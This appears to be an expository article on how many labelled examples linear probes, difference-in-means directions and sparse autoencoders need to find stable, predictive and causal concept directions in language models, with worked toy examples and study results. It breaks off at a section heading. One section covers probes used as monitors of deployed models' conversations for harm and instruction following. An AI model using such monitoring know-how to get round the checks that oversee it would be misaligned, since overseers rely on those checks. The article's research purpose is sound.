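# How much data probing methods need to find reliable directions in language models

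## What an internal direction is, and what data and reliability mean

Probing methods read concepts from a neural network's internal state. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and updates that list many times before it predicts the next word. A single direction in the space of these numbers often tracks a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a text is in French. Once researchers have found the direction, they can use it to detect the concept while the model runs, or shift the numbers along it to change the model's behaviour.

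Suppose a researcher has 20 labelled sentences, ten true and ten false, and a model whose lists are 4,096 numbers long. The researcher can compute a direction in seconds, and it can separate the 20 sentences perfectly, because with so many more numbers than sentences some direction almost always does. Perfect separation therefore doesn't show whether the direction will sort a new sentence correctly, whether another 20 sentences would have produced a similar direction, or whether the model uses it.

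### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most research on directions takes activations from the residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Its width, d, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

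No single number in the list has to mean anything. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve all d numbers at once. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and a text's score along it is the dot product

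v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d

where x is the text's activation. Since a text has many tokens, someone has to choose which activation stands for the whole. The last token's is a common choice, and the average over all tokens is another.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give it two core claims: the vectors of several concepts add up when the concepts occur together, and the intensity of a concept shows in the length of its vector. For one concept this comes to

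x = αv + r

where α is the strength of the concept in the text and r is everything else the activation carries. The direction v stays the same from text to text while α varies.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) uses this decomposition and gives a reason to expect it. Parts of a transformer pass information to one another through linear maps, so any concept that a later part reads out through such a map has to occupy the same subspace (a line, a plane or something larger) in every context. Showing that this subspace is a single line requires further assumptions.

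How much of a model works this way is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false for at least some models, where the days of the week, for example, can lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one location inside it, one feature and one set of texts. Claims about data should be just as specific, since "fifty examples are enough" can only be true of a particular concept, at a particular layer of a particular model, on a particular kind of text.

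According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). Because these directions overlap slightly, each concept has a small effect on the scores of others.

### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method starts from labelled examples, which are texts that someone has marked as showing the concept (positives) or not showing it (negatives). Write μ⁺ for the average activation of the positives and μ⁻ for that of the negatives. The difference in means is

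v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

usually rescaled to length 1. There is nothing to fit. If the examples come as contrast pairs, two texts that differ as far as possible only in the concept, the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations to predict the label. The logistic probe gives each activation a probability of being positive,

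P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and training picks the weights w and the offset b that make the observed labels most probable. The direction is w. Training usually includes regularisation, a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights, which steadies the probe when examples are few.

The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth* with a two-dimensional picture, which the following example illustrates with small numbers. Suppose a model with d = 2 represents truth along (1, 0) and formality, an unrelated concept, along (1, 1). Three true sentences, one informal, one neutral and one formal, have the activations (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Three false sentences, in the same order, have the activations (−2, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1).

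The true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). Formality averages out, so the difference in means points along (1, 0), which is exactly the truth direction. But the informal true sentence and the formal false one both score 0 along this direction, so it doesn't separate them. A logistic probe with a very small penalty ends up pointing along (1, −1), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Every true sentence then scores 1 and every false one −1 (before rescaling), because formality changes both coordinates by the same amount, which cancels when the second is subtracted from the first.

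The logistic probe is better for reading off the label but worse for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the model's output. Adding (1, 0) raises truth by one unit and leaves formality unchanged, whereas adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises truth by two units and lowers formality by one, since (1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1).

Regularisation connects the two methods. Ridge regression puts the same penalty on a probe that predicts a number. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that as λ grows, the ridge weights turn towards the covariance between the activations and the target. With a yes-or-no label, that covariance is the difference in means up to a scaling factor, so a heavily penalised probe is close to a difference in means.

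A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from unlabelled activations. It rewrites each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

x ≈ c + f₁(x)u₁ + f₂(x)u₂ + … + f_F(x)u_F

and its training, in the form that Templeton and colleagues use, penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the f's, so that most of them are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry, with its direction u and its activation strength f, is a latent, and a researcher interested in truth has to search the dictionary for a latent that tracks it.

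### Comparing and scoring directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and −1 for opposite directions. In the toy example, the two methods' directions are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71. The size of cosine expected by chance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.5 is far larger than chance would typically produce, even though the directions are still 60 degrees apart.

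The measure also depends on an assumption about geometry. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that stretching or skewing the space of a model's output vectors, and adjusting the space of its context vectors to match, changes cosines but leaves every prediction unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) add in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a difference in means is a displacement, while a probe's weights are a rule for reading a value from a vector, and that the two respond differently to such a change.

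Doubling the second coordinate of every toy activation leaves the difference in means at (1, 0), but the probe now needs the weights (1, −½) to give the same scores as before. The cosine between the two directions rises from 0.71 to 0.89, although no sentence's score has changed. Cosines between repeated runs of one method on one layer are therefore safer to interpret than cosines between a probe and a difference in means.

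The usual score for classification is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The toy data has nine pairs of a true and a false sentence. The difference in means ranks eight pairs correctly and ties on one, so its AUROC is 8.5/9, or about 0.94. The logistic probe ranks all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

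A learning curve plots a method's score on examples held out of training against the number of training examples. The half-gain size is the number of training examples at which the score has made half of its total gain. If AUROC starts at 0.5 and levels off at 0.9, the half-gain size is the number at which it reaches 0.7.

### What counts as data

Papers report the amount of data in units that can't be compared directly. For a probe or a difference in means, the figure is normally the number of labelled examples per concept, and each new concept needs its own set. Even this count is ambiguous, because a contrast pair contains two texts and a 30-token sentence can supply either one activation or 30, though the 30 are far from independent.

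Researchers train an SAE on unlabelled text instead, which they count in tokens and need in far larger amounts than any labelled set. But they train it only once for a given model and layer, and that training covers every concept in the dictionary.

Testing also takes data. If the researcher with 20 sentences sets aside five true and five false ones for testing, only 10 remain for training. The AUROC is then computed from 25 pairs, so without ties it can change only in steps of 0.04. Choosing the best of several layers or values of λ requires more data, because the examples used to make that choice can't also be used to score it fairly.

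Some methods also rely on data that other people have already used. A researcher who downloads a ready-made SAE and picks out a latent with 20 labelled sentences has used 20 examples, but the people who trained the SAE used an enormous amount of text. Both counts are correct, and the smaller one is what matters to a researcher with little money whose model already has an SAE. The larger count matters when the model is new, because an SAE must first be trained for it.

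The need for labels also limits what probes can find, regardless of the number of examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe the longstanding criticism that supervised probes find only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined well enough to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this criticism to defend SAEs. They accept that simpler methods may do better when the concept is known at the start, as in checking whether a text mentions dogs. When the researcher hopes to discover the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline, an SAE can supply a list of candidates, but there are no labels to train a probe on.

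The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to the researcher with 20 labelled sentences, who has already chosen a concept. With SAEs, a person or another language model still has to work out what each latent represents.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Predictive reliability means that the direction classifies new examples well, including examples unlike those used to find it. Park and colleagues describe a collection whose French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on this collection can pick up some of the male–female difference, score well on held-out texts from the same collection, and still misclassify French texts about women.

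Directional stability means that repeating the method on fresh or resampled data gives nearly the same direction. If we drop the informal true sentence and the formal false one from the toy data, the remaining true sentences are more formal than the remaining false ones. The difference in means then rotates by 18 degrees, to (3, 1), and the lightly penalised logistic probe rotates by 45 degrees, from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The old and new directions all classify the four remaining sentences correctly, so the change can't be detected from accuracy on them.

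A direction has a causal effect if adding or removing it inside the model changes the model's behaviour in the way expected from the concept. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, when a concept becomes readable from the activations, and using it, when later computation draws on it to produce the output. A probe tests only whether the representation has formed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that a direction that predicts the label significantly better than chance carries information about the label, but the model may still not use it to produce the behaviour.

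An intervention must also have the correct effect, not just some effect. To measure this, which they call intervention faithfulness, Emneby and colleagues shift the represented value by a known amount and check how far the model's output is from the correct output for the shifted value.

A method can pass any one of these tests and fail another. A large but biased set of examples yields a very stable direction for the wrong concept. In the full toy data, (1, 0) is the cleaner direction for steering but the poorer classifier. Which failure matters depends on what the direction is for. A monitor that only raises alarms can rely on a direction the model never uses, and Sharkey and colleagues allow this if the correlation holds on the texts where the monitor will run. Steering requires a direction the model does use. A claim about how the model itself represents truth requires that too, and the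 direction must also stay nearly the same when it is estimated from a new sample. From here on, "fidelity" means the combination of predictive reliability, directional stability and causal effect.

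## Statistical theory: how many examples a direction needs

Statistics can address two of the three parts of fidelity, predictive reliability and directional stability, but not causal effect.

### Why perfect training accuracy shows nothing

A linear probe divides activation space with a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to sort the points into two classes, and hyperplanes through the origin can produce

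C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

of them. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that a hyperplane can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. There are C(n, d−1) labellings of this second kind, so C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and the formula follows by repetition.

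When n is no larger than d, the formula gives 2ⁿ, which is every labelling. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore fit the true labels, the reversed labels or the results of 200 coin tosses. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, put the capacity of such a boundary at 2d points, the number at which it can fit exactly half of all labellings. The change around that number is abrupt. For d = 4,096 the capacity is 8,192, and the formula gives 98% of labellings at 8,000 examples but only about 1% at 8,400. (A probe's offset b adds one dimension, which makes no practical difference here.)

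The same counting shows that a probe can fit its examples perfectly and still leave the class of many new texts undetermined. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the examples puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. As long as there are no more examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Even with 16,384 examples in 4,096 dimensions, about a third of new points are ambiguous when the labelling is a random separable one. Real probes are helped by the fact that examples of one class tend to bunch together and training algorithms tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Cover deliberately left out both effects.

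Real activations are often separable too. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear classifiers at 28 layers on each of six datasets and reached zero training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. The count is approximate because some fits didn't converge. On one dataset of general claims, 24 of the 28 layers were separable, but the paper's tuned probes classified only 72% to 75% of held-out claims correctly at their best layers.

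### The noise in an averaged direction

The error of a direction averaged from contrast pairs is easy to work out. Suppose the difference between the two activations in pair i is

δᵢ = s + εᵢ

where s is the concept's true vector, the same in every pair, and εᵢ is noise that averages zero and is independent from pair to pair. Let V be the total variance of the noise, summed over all d coordinates. The average of n pairs is then s plus a leftover noise vector with total variance V/n.

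If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the leftover is almost at right angles to s, as random vectors in large spaces usually are. The average is therefore the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with sides ‖s‖ and √(V/n). Writing r for V/‖s‖², the noise variance relative to the squared length of the signal, its expected cosine with the truth is about

c = 1 / √(1 + r/n)

and solving for n gives the number of pairs that a target cosine requires:

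n = r · c² / (1 − c²)

The table gives the results for r = 25, which is realistic because it nearly reproduces the convergence that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports for most of its datasets.

| Pairs | Cosine with the truth | Angle from the truth | Cosine between two independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 79° | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.50 |
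| 107 | 0.90 | 26° | 0.81 |
| 231 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.90 |
| 1,231 | 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 |

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 roughly doubles the number of pairs needed, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than five. The number is also proportional to r, so halving the noise with more closely matched pairs improves the estimate as much as doubling the number of pairs.

The last column is c² because each of the two samples has its own noise. Researchers can measure this quantity without knowing the true direction, but they have to use separate samples. If two runs each keep a random 80% of the same 25 pairs, they share most of their noise. With r = 25, their directions will then have a cosine of about 0.89 with each other, although each has a cosine of only 0.67 with the true direction.

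*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference in means falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random negative examples grows. It finds the same rate for the two more elaborate estimators it studies, both trained classifiers. The theorem treats the positive examples as fixed, so it doesn't cover the noise from having few of them.

### What more data can't average out

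The formula assumes that each pair is drawn independently. In practice, groups of pairs often share a speaker, a template or a topic. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured the effect of shared speakers in a speech model, using emotion directions built from recordings of ten speakers. When two emotion directions came from the same ten speakers, roughly a third of their apparent similarity was due to the shared voices and disappeared when each direction was built from a different half of the speakers.

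Noise shared across recordings limits how high the cosine can go. Suppose that 5 of the 25 units of noise in the example come from the speaker's voice and the other 20 from the individual recording. With ten speakers, extra recordings average out the 20 units but leave 5/10 = 0.5, so the cosine can't exceed 1/√1.5, or 0.82, without new speakers. For text, it is likewise better to write ten new templates before filling the old ones with another thousand names.

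The speech study also shows that these cosines can mislead when read in isolation. Between the two halves of the speakers, the anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, which looks respectable in a high-dimensional space. But the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60, so much of what was stable in the anger direction was not specific to anger.

Bias is worse than shared noise, because even new families of pairs don't remove it if they all have the same fault. If the true sentences are consistently more formal than the false ones, the noise has a nonzero mean b, and the average converges to s + b. If b is half as long as s and at right angles to it, the cosine between the average and s levels off at 0.89, and a stability test can't reveal the problem. Removing the bias requires changing the pairs so that formality is independent of truth.

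Theory from neuroscience similarly implies that more training data removes only some kinds of error. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) breaks the error of a linear readout into several terms. Some shrink to zero as training examples accumulate. The terms that depend on whether different variables lie along orthogonal directions, and on whether the noise avoids those directions, stay the same at any sample size.

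### Classifying well before the direction settles

An estimated direction can be far from the true one and still classify fairly well. Suppose the noise is equally large in every dimension and the two classes lie D standard deviations apart along the true direction. Then r = 2d/D² for unmatched examples. Along an estimated direction whose cosine with the true direction is c, the classes lie cD standard deviations apart. If the noise is Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(cD/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

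Suppose D = 3 and d = 4,096, so that r is about 910. The true direction has an AUROC of 0.98. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.31 with the true direction and an AUROC of 0.75. With 910 of each, the cosine is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.93. Reaching a cosine of 0.90 takes nearly 3,900 of each, and by then the AUROC is close to 0.98. A dataset large enough to train a detector may therefore be far too small to support a claim about where the direction points.

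Real noise is usually concentrated in fewer dimensions, which is one reason measured values of r can be as low as 25. In the equal-noise case, r/n becomes (2/D²) × (d/n), so for a given D, only the ratio of dimensions to examples matters.

### Why logistic probes need a penalty

Logistic regression has an additional problem when examples are few. Suppose weights w separate the training data perfectly. Doubling w leaves the boundary where it was but makes every prediction more confident, and since every prediction is correct, the loss falls. An example that scores 1 on the correct side has a loss of 0.31; after the weights grow tenfold, its loss is 0.00005. The loss keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no finite w minimizes it.

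The weights a computer returns then depend on when the algorithm stops. Gao and colleagues describe them as large, poorly conditioned and numerically unstable. The predicted probabilities are also nearly all 0 or 1, whatever the real uncertainty. If training runs long enough, the direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary.

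A ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², stops the weights from growing without bound. In one dimension, with positives at 1 and negatives at −1, the weight settles at about 1.6 for λ = 0.1. A heavy penalty also changes the direction, pulling it towards the difference in means, which depends on every example.

The remaining problem is choosing λ. Gao and colleagues' ridge-adaptive logistic probe rescales each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, then tries 100 values of λ on a validation set. It keeps the most accurate value and refits the probe on the training and validation examples together. This takes little computing time, but it requires labeled examples for validation. With 20 examples and their split, which reserves 16% for validation, the choice among 100 values would be based on three sentences.

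### The ratio of examples to dimensions

Gao and colleagues explain the behaviour of such probes with a Gaussian teacher–student model. Activations are random Gaussian vectors, and a fixed teacher direction generates the labels. A text is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the text's score along that direction. The standard deviation of t, written κ, measures how clear the labels are. The student is a ridge logistic probe fitted to n of these labelled activations.

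The analysis lets n and d grow together with the ratio δ = n/d held constant. It splits the student's weights into a part of length a along the teacher and a part of length q at right angles to it, which is pure noise. In the limit neither length is random any more, and three equations determine them from δ, κ and λ. The student's cosine with the teacher is

a / √(a² + q²)

and two students trained on separate samples agree at about a²/(a² + q²), the square of this value, just as with averaged pairs.

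Accuracy depends only on a/q and κ. At a/q = 0 the student performs at chance, and as a/q grows its accuracy approaches the maximum that the label noise allows. If the labels have no noise, accuracy is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between student and teacher, so a cosine of 0.90 gives 86% and a cosine of 0.99 gives 95.5%. Errors in direction lower accuracy more here than in the previous example, because these classes don't form separate clusters and many texts lie close to the boundary.

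Using 500 examples for a model with d = 4,096 is equivalent to using 1,000 for a model twice as wide, provided that the concept is equally clear in both. That condition may well fail, since a larger model can represent a concept more distinctly. Gao and colleagues say that the Gaussian model is meant to explain trends and isn't a realistic description of activations. It doesn't give the number of examples needed for a real concept.

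They also tested whether real activations follow the predicted trend. For each combination of two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), three datasets and two layers, they trained probes on six fractions of the data with five random seeds each. They compared the held-out accuracy with a prediction based on the theory's accuracy formula. Across the 12 combinations, the median rank correlation was 0.86 (lowest 0.60) and the median linear correlation was 0.90.

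I would be wrong to call this strong support.

The correlations are the highest over a grid of λ values, and each is based on only six points. The prediction also uses statistics measured from the fitted probe at each sample size. Since d never changes within a setting, the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio n/d from the effect of n alone. It shows that accuracy on real activations rises with n along roughly the expected curve.

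### How much test data a claim needs

If a probe's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on m independent test items has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / m )

The standard error for 90% accuracy on 50 items is 4.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 82% to 98%. Cutting the standard error to one point takes 900 items. The items must also be independent. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject on the same side of the train-test split, their method's lead over a rival on one dataset fell from 1.94 points to 0.01.

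Comparing two probes on the same items is more efficient than comparing two separate accuracies, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the items on which they disagree. If the first probe alone is right on A items and the second alone on B items, the test statistic is (A − B)²/(A + B), and a large value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual target for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, is 80%. If two probes disagree on a fifth of the items, a standard approximation puts the number of test items needed for that power at about 155 for a 10-point gap in accuracy and about 1,700 for a 3-point gap.

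Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimate power by simulation instead. A researcher runs a pilot study, repeatedly draws test sets of a given size from its results, applies McNemar's test to each, and counts how often the result is significant. In one case, they compared how well BERT, an early transformer language model, and GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, distinguished past from present tense. The accuracies differed by about three points in most samples. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect this difference reliably, but 4,096 sentences were enough. Only 256 test items were needed to detect a difference of about 13 points between BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text.

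Their method also recommends a training set size. It uses a generalisation bound, a worst-case limit on the error of a fitted classifier, to calculate how many examples would guarantee precision to within half the accuracy gap found in the pilot study. For the comparison of BERT with GloVe, the recommended size ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot sample, although 16,384 turned out to be enough.

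The bound isn't a real guarantee either, because it requires a count of all possible classifiers and Zhu and colleagues undercount them. For a probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, they count 2³² × (D + 1) classifiers, but the weights vary independently, so the correct number is 2 to the power 32(D + 1). With D = 768, this correction would multiply the recommended amount of data by more than 350. The power simulation is the part worth using, and it doesn't depend on the bound.

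### When no linear probe can read the concept

Everything so far assumes that some direction recovers the concept. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that there may be no such direction, even when the model represents every concept as a direction. Under superposition there are more concepts than dimensions, and a concept can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, meaning that no linear rule recovers it.

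Suppose, for example, that a model with d = 2 represents three concepts as the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), each either present or absent, with at most two present at once. All seven possible activations are different, so a flexible enough decoder can always identify which concepts are present. But the third concept alone gives (0.6, 0.6), which lies on the line between (0, 0), where no concept is present, and (1, 1), where the first two are. No linear boundary can therefore separate the activations that contain the third concept from those that don't.

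Suppose that the first two concepts never occur together in the training data. A probe that checks whether the coordinates add up to more than 1.1 then detects the third concept perfectly, both in training and on held-out examples from the same source. When the first two concepts do occur together, the sum is 2 and the probe gives a false positive. More data from the same source won't reveal this error. Examples that combine the first two concepts will reveal it, but training on them can't produce a linear probe that fixes it.

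How likely this is in a large model depends on how many concepts are active at once. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear decoding requires about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. By these estimates, a model with 4,096 dimensions has enough for non-linear decoding but not for linear decoding. The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because they come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to 1. By the same formula, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for linear decoding if fewer than about 40 of the million concepts were active at once.

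Superposition alone doesn't prevent linear probes from working. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds the same gap between linear and non-linear decoding, but also shows that the number of linearly accessible features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues demonstrate the failure on synthetic data, where they know the true concepts and can withhold chosen combinations from training. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached 83% accuracy on the withheld combinations. Sparse coding, which searches separately for the best way to express each activation as a sum of a few dictionary directions, reached 92% with a dictionary learned from the data. With the true dictionary, it stayed at about 97% even for 10,000 concepts, so the activations did contain the needed information. SAEs did no better than linear probes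 at any training size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's fixed encoder in their published abstract, but to the dictionary the SAE learns in their later text.

The differences nearly disappear on a real model. On eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe averaged 95.6% accuracy, sparse coding 95.8% and the SAE 94.6%. These tests draw training and test texts from the same distribution, and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so no one has yet directly shown the synthetic failure in a language model.

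## Learning-curve experiments on labelled probes

The formulas so far depend on how clearly a model represents a concept, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers therefore measure learning curves to find out whether a particular concept needs 20 labelled examples or 2,000.

### Learning speed as a measurement

Early interest in learning curves came from doubts about what a probe's accuracy shows. Around 2019, researchers were training probes to read grammar from models such as ELMo, which gives each word a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. A probe might label nouns and verbs correctly because the vectors carry grammatical information, or because it has memorised which words are usually nouns.

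Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, used that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same type of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on random tags, so memorising could account for most of its success.

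Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. For parts of speech, selectivity rose and accuracy on the real task hardly fell, which suggests that grammar takes fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary list of tags. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same cut markedly lowered accuracy on the real task.

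*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, unlike real language, and that pure memorising is then the best strategy. Later work designs the control to rule out a particular shortcut. For instance, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position in a model's written reasoning, because position alone predicts some of the labels.

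Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned the speed of learning into a single number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations of 16 sentences, but only Alice knows which sentences are true. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which a probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions save bits. Their online code works in blocks:

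1. Alice sends the first four labels without any prediction, at 1 bit each. Cost: 4 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those four. Say it gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 for each of the next four sentences. Each label costs 0.51 bits. Cost: 2.1 bits.
3. They retrain on all eight. Say the probability of the correct label is now 0.9 for each of the last eight sentences. Each label costs 0.15 bits. Cost: 1.2 bits.

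The total is 7.3 bits, against 16 without a probe. Now take a concept that the probe learns more slowly, with probabilities of 0.5 in step 2 and 0.6 in step 3. The total is 13.9 bits, even if both probes end up equally accurate once they have trained on all 16 sentences. In general, with K possible labels and block boundaries t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

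where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The number behaves like the area above a learning curve. Confident mistakes are expensive (a correct label with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits), so an unpenalised logistic probe does badly.

Code length can show that real labels are easier to extract than random ones even when accuracy suggests the opposite. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Researchers still occasionally use description-length probes, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

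The number of bits is awkward for someone with a labelling budget, though, because it depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an example in which one representation contains a noisy copy of the label and another contains raw data from which a probe can eventually compute the label exactly. The noisy copy scores better on a small dataset, but the raw data scores better on a large one. They propose choosing an acceptable loss first and counting the examples needed to reach it, which is close to what a researcher buying labels wants to know.

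### Three concepts with different data needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to measure how much data a probe needs. It studies monitors, which are probes run on a deployed model's conversations, and compares three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply is harmful to a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. The 14 evaluation sets, four each for the first two concepts and six for instruction following, contain 6,462 conversations in total.

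Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, which only defined the concept, or a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws for most sample sizes. The main model probed was Gemma-3-27B-IT, at one layer, and three smaller models served as a check. The probe scores every token with the same linear rule and takes a weighted average of the scores.

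The table gives the AUROC on Gemma with detailed prompts, averaged over the four generators. Saturation is the smallest training size after which no doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC.

| Concept | 10 samples | 30 | 80 | 350 | 590 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 110–170 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 110–350 |
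| Instruction following | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 350 or more |

For instruction following, the curves for two of the four generators were still rising at 590 samples. The saturation points are approximate, because random variation between draws can shift one by a full step in the grid of sample sizes.

To compare all the curves on one scale, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k)

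where A(n) is the AUROC after n samples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k sets its steepness. When n = m, the fraction is one half, so m is the half-gain size. Its median was 22 samples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

The half-gain size doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs to perform well. If k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 200 samples when m is 22 and nearly 1,500 when m is 164. Concepts with the same half-gain size can also need different amounts of data. The high-stakes and harmful-reply concepts both have a median half-gain size of 22, but the average high-stakes probe passes an AUROC of 0.90 somewhere between 30 and 80 samples, while the average harmful-reply probe hasn't reached it at 590. Whitney and colleagues' fixed target would show this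 difference.

The fits are also imprecise. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. Another 68 curves were flat and so have no half-gain size, and 49 of those came from instruction-following sets whose probes never beat chance. The median of 164 therefore leaves out many of the worst cases.

To explain why m differs, Checkervarty split the variance in log m across 383 curves by source. The evaluation set accounted for 42–45% of the variance, mostly because of the concept it belonged to. The generator (the person or model that writes the examples), the probed model and the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. About half the variance remained unexplained, and a good part of that was noise from the random draws. Within instruction following alone, the generator mattered as much as the evaluation set.

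Checkervarty looked for an easily computed property of the activations that could be used to predict a concept's data need before generating any data. None of the 118 candidates, which included the spread of the classes and the number of principal components a classifier needs, predicted the half-gain size better than knowing which concept it was.

### Why one concept needs more examples than another

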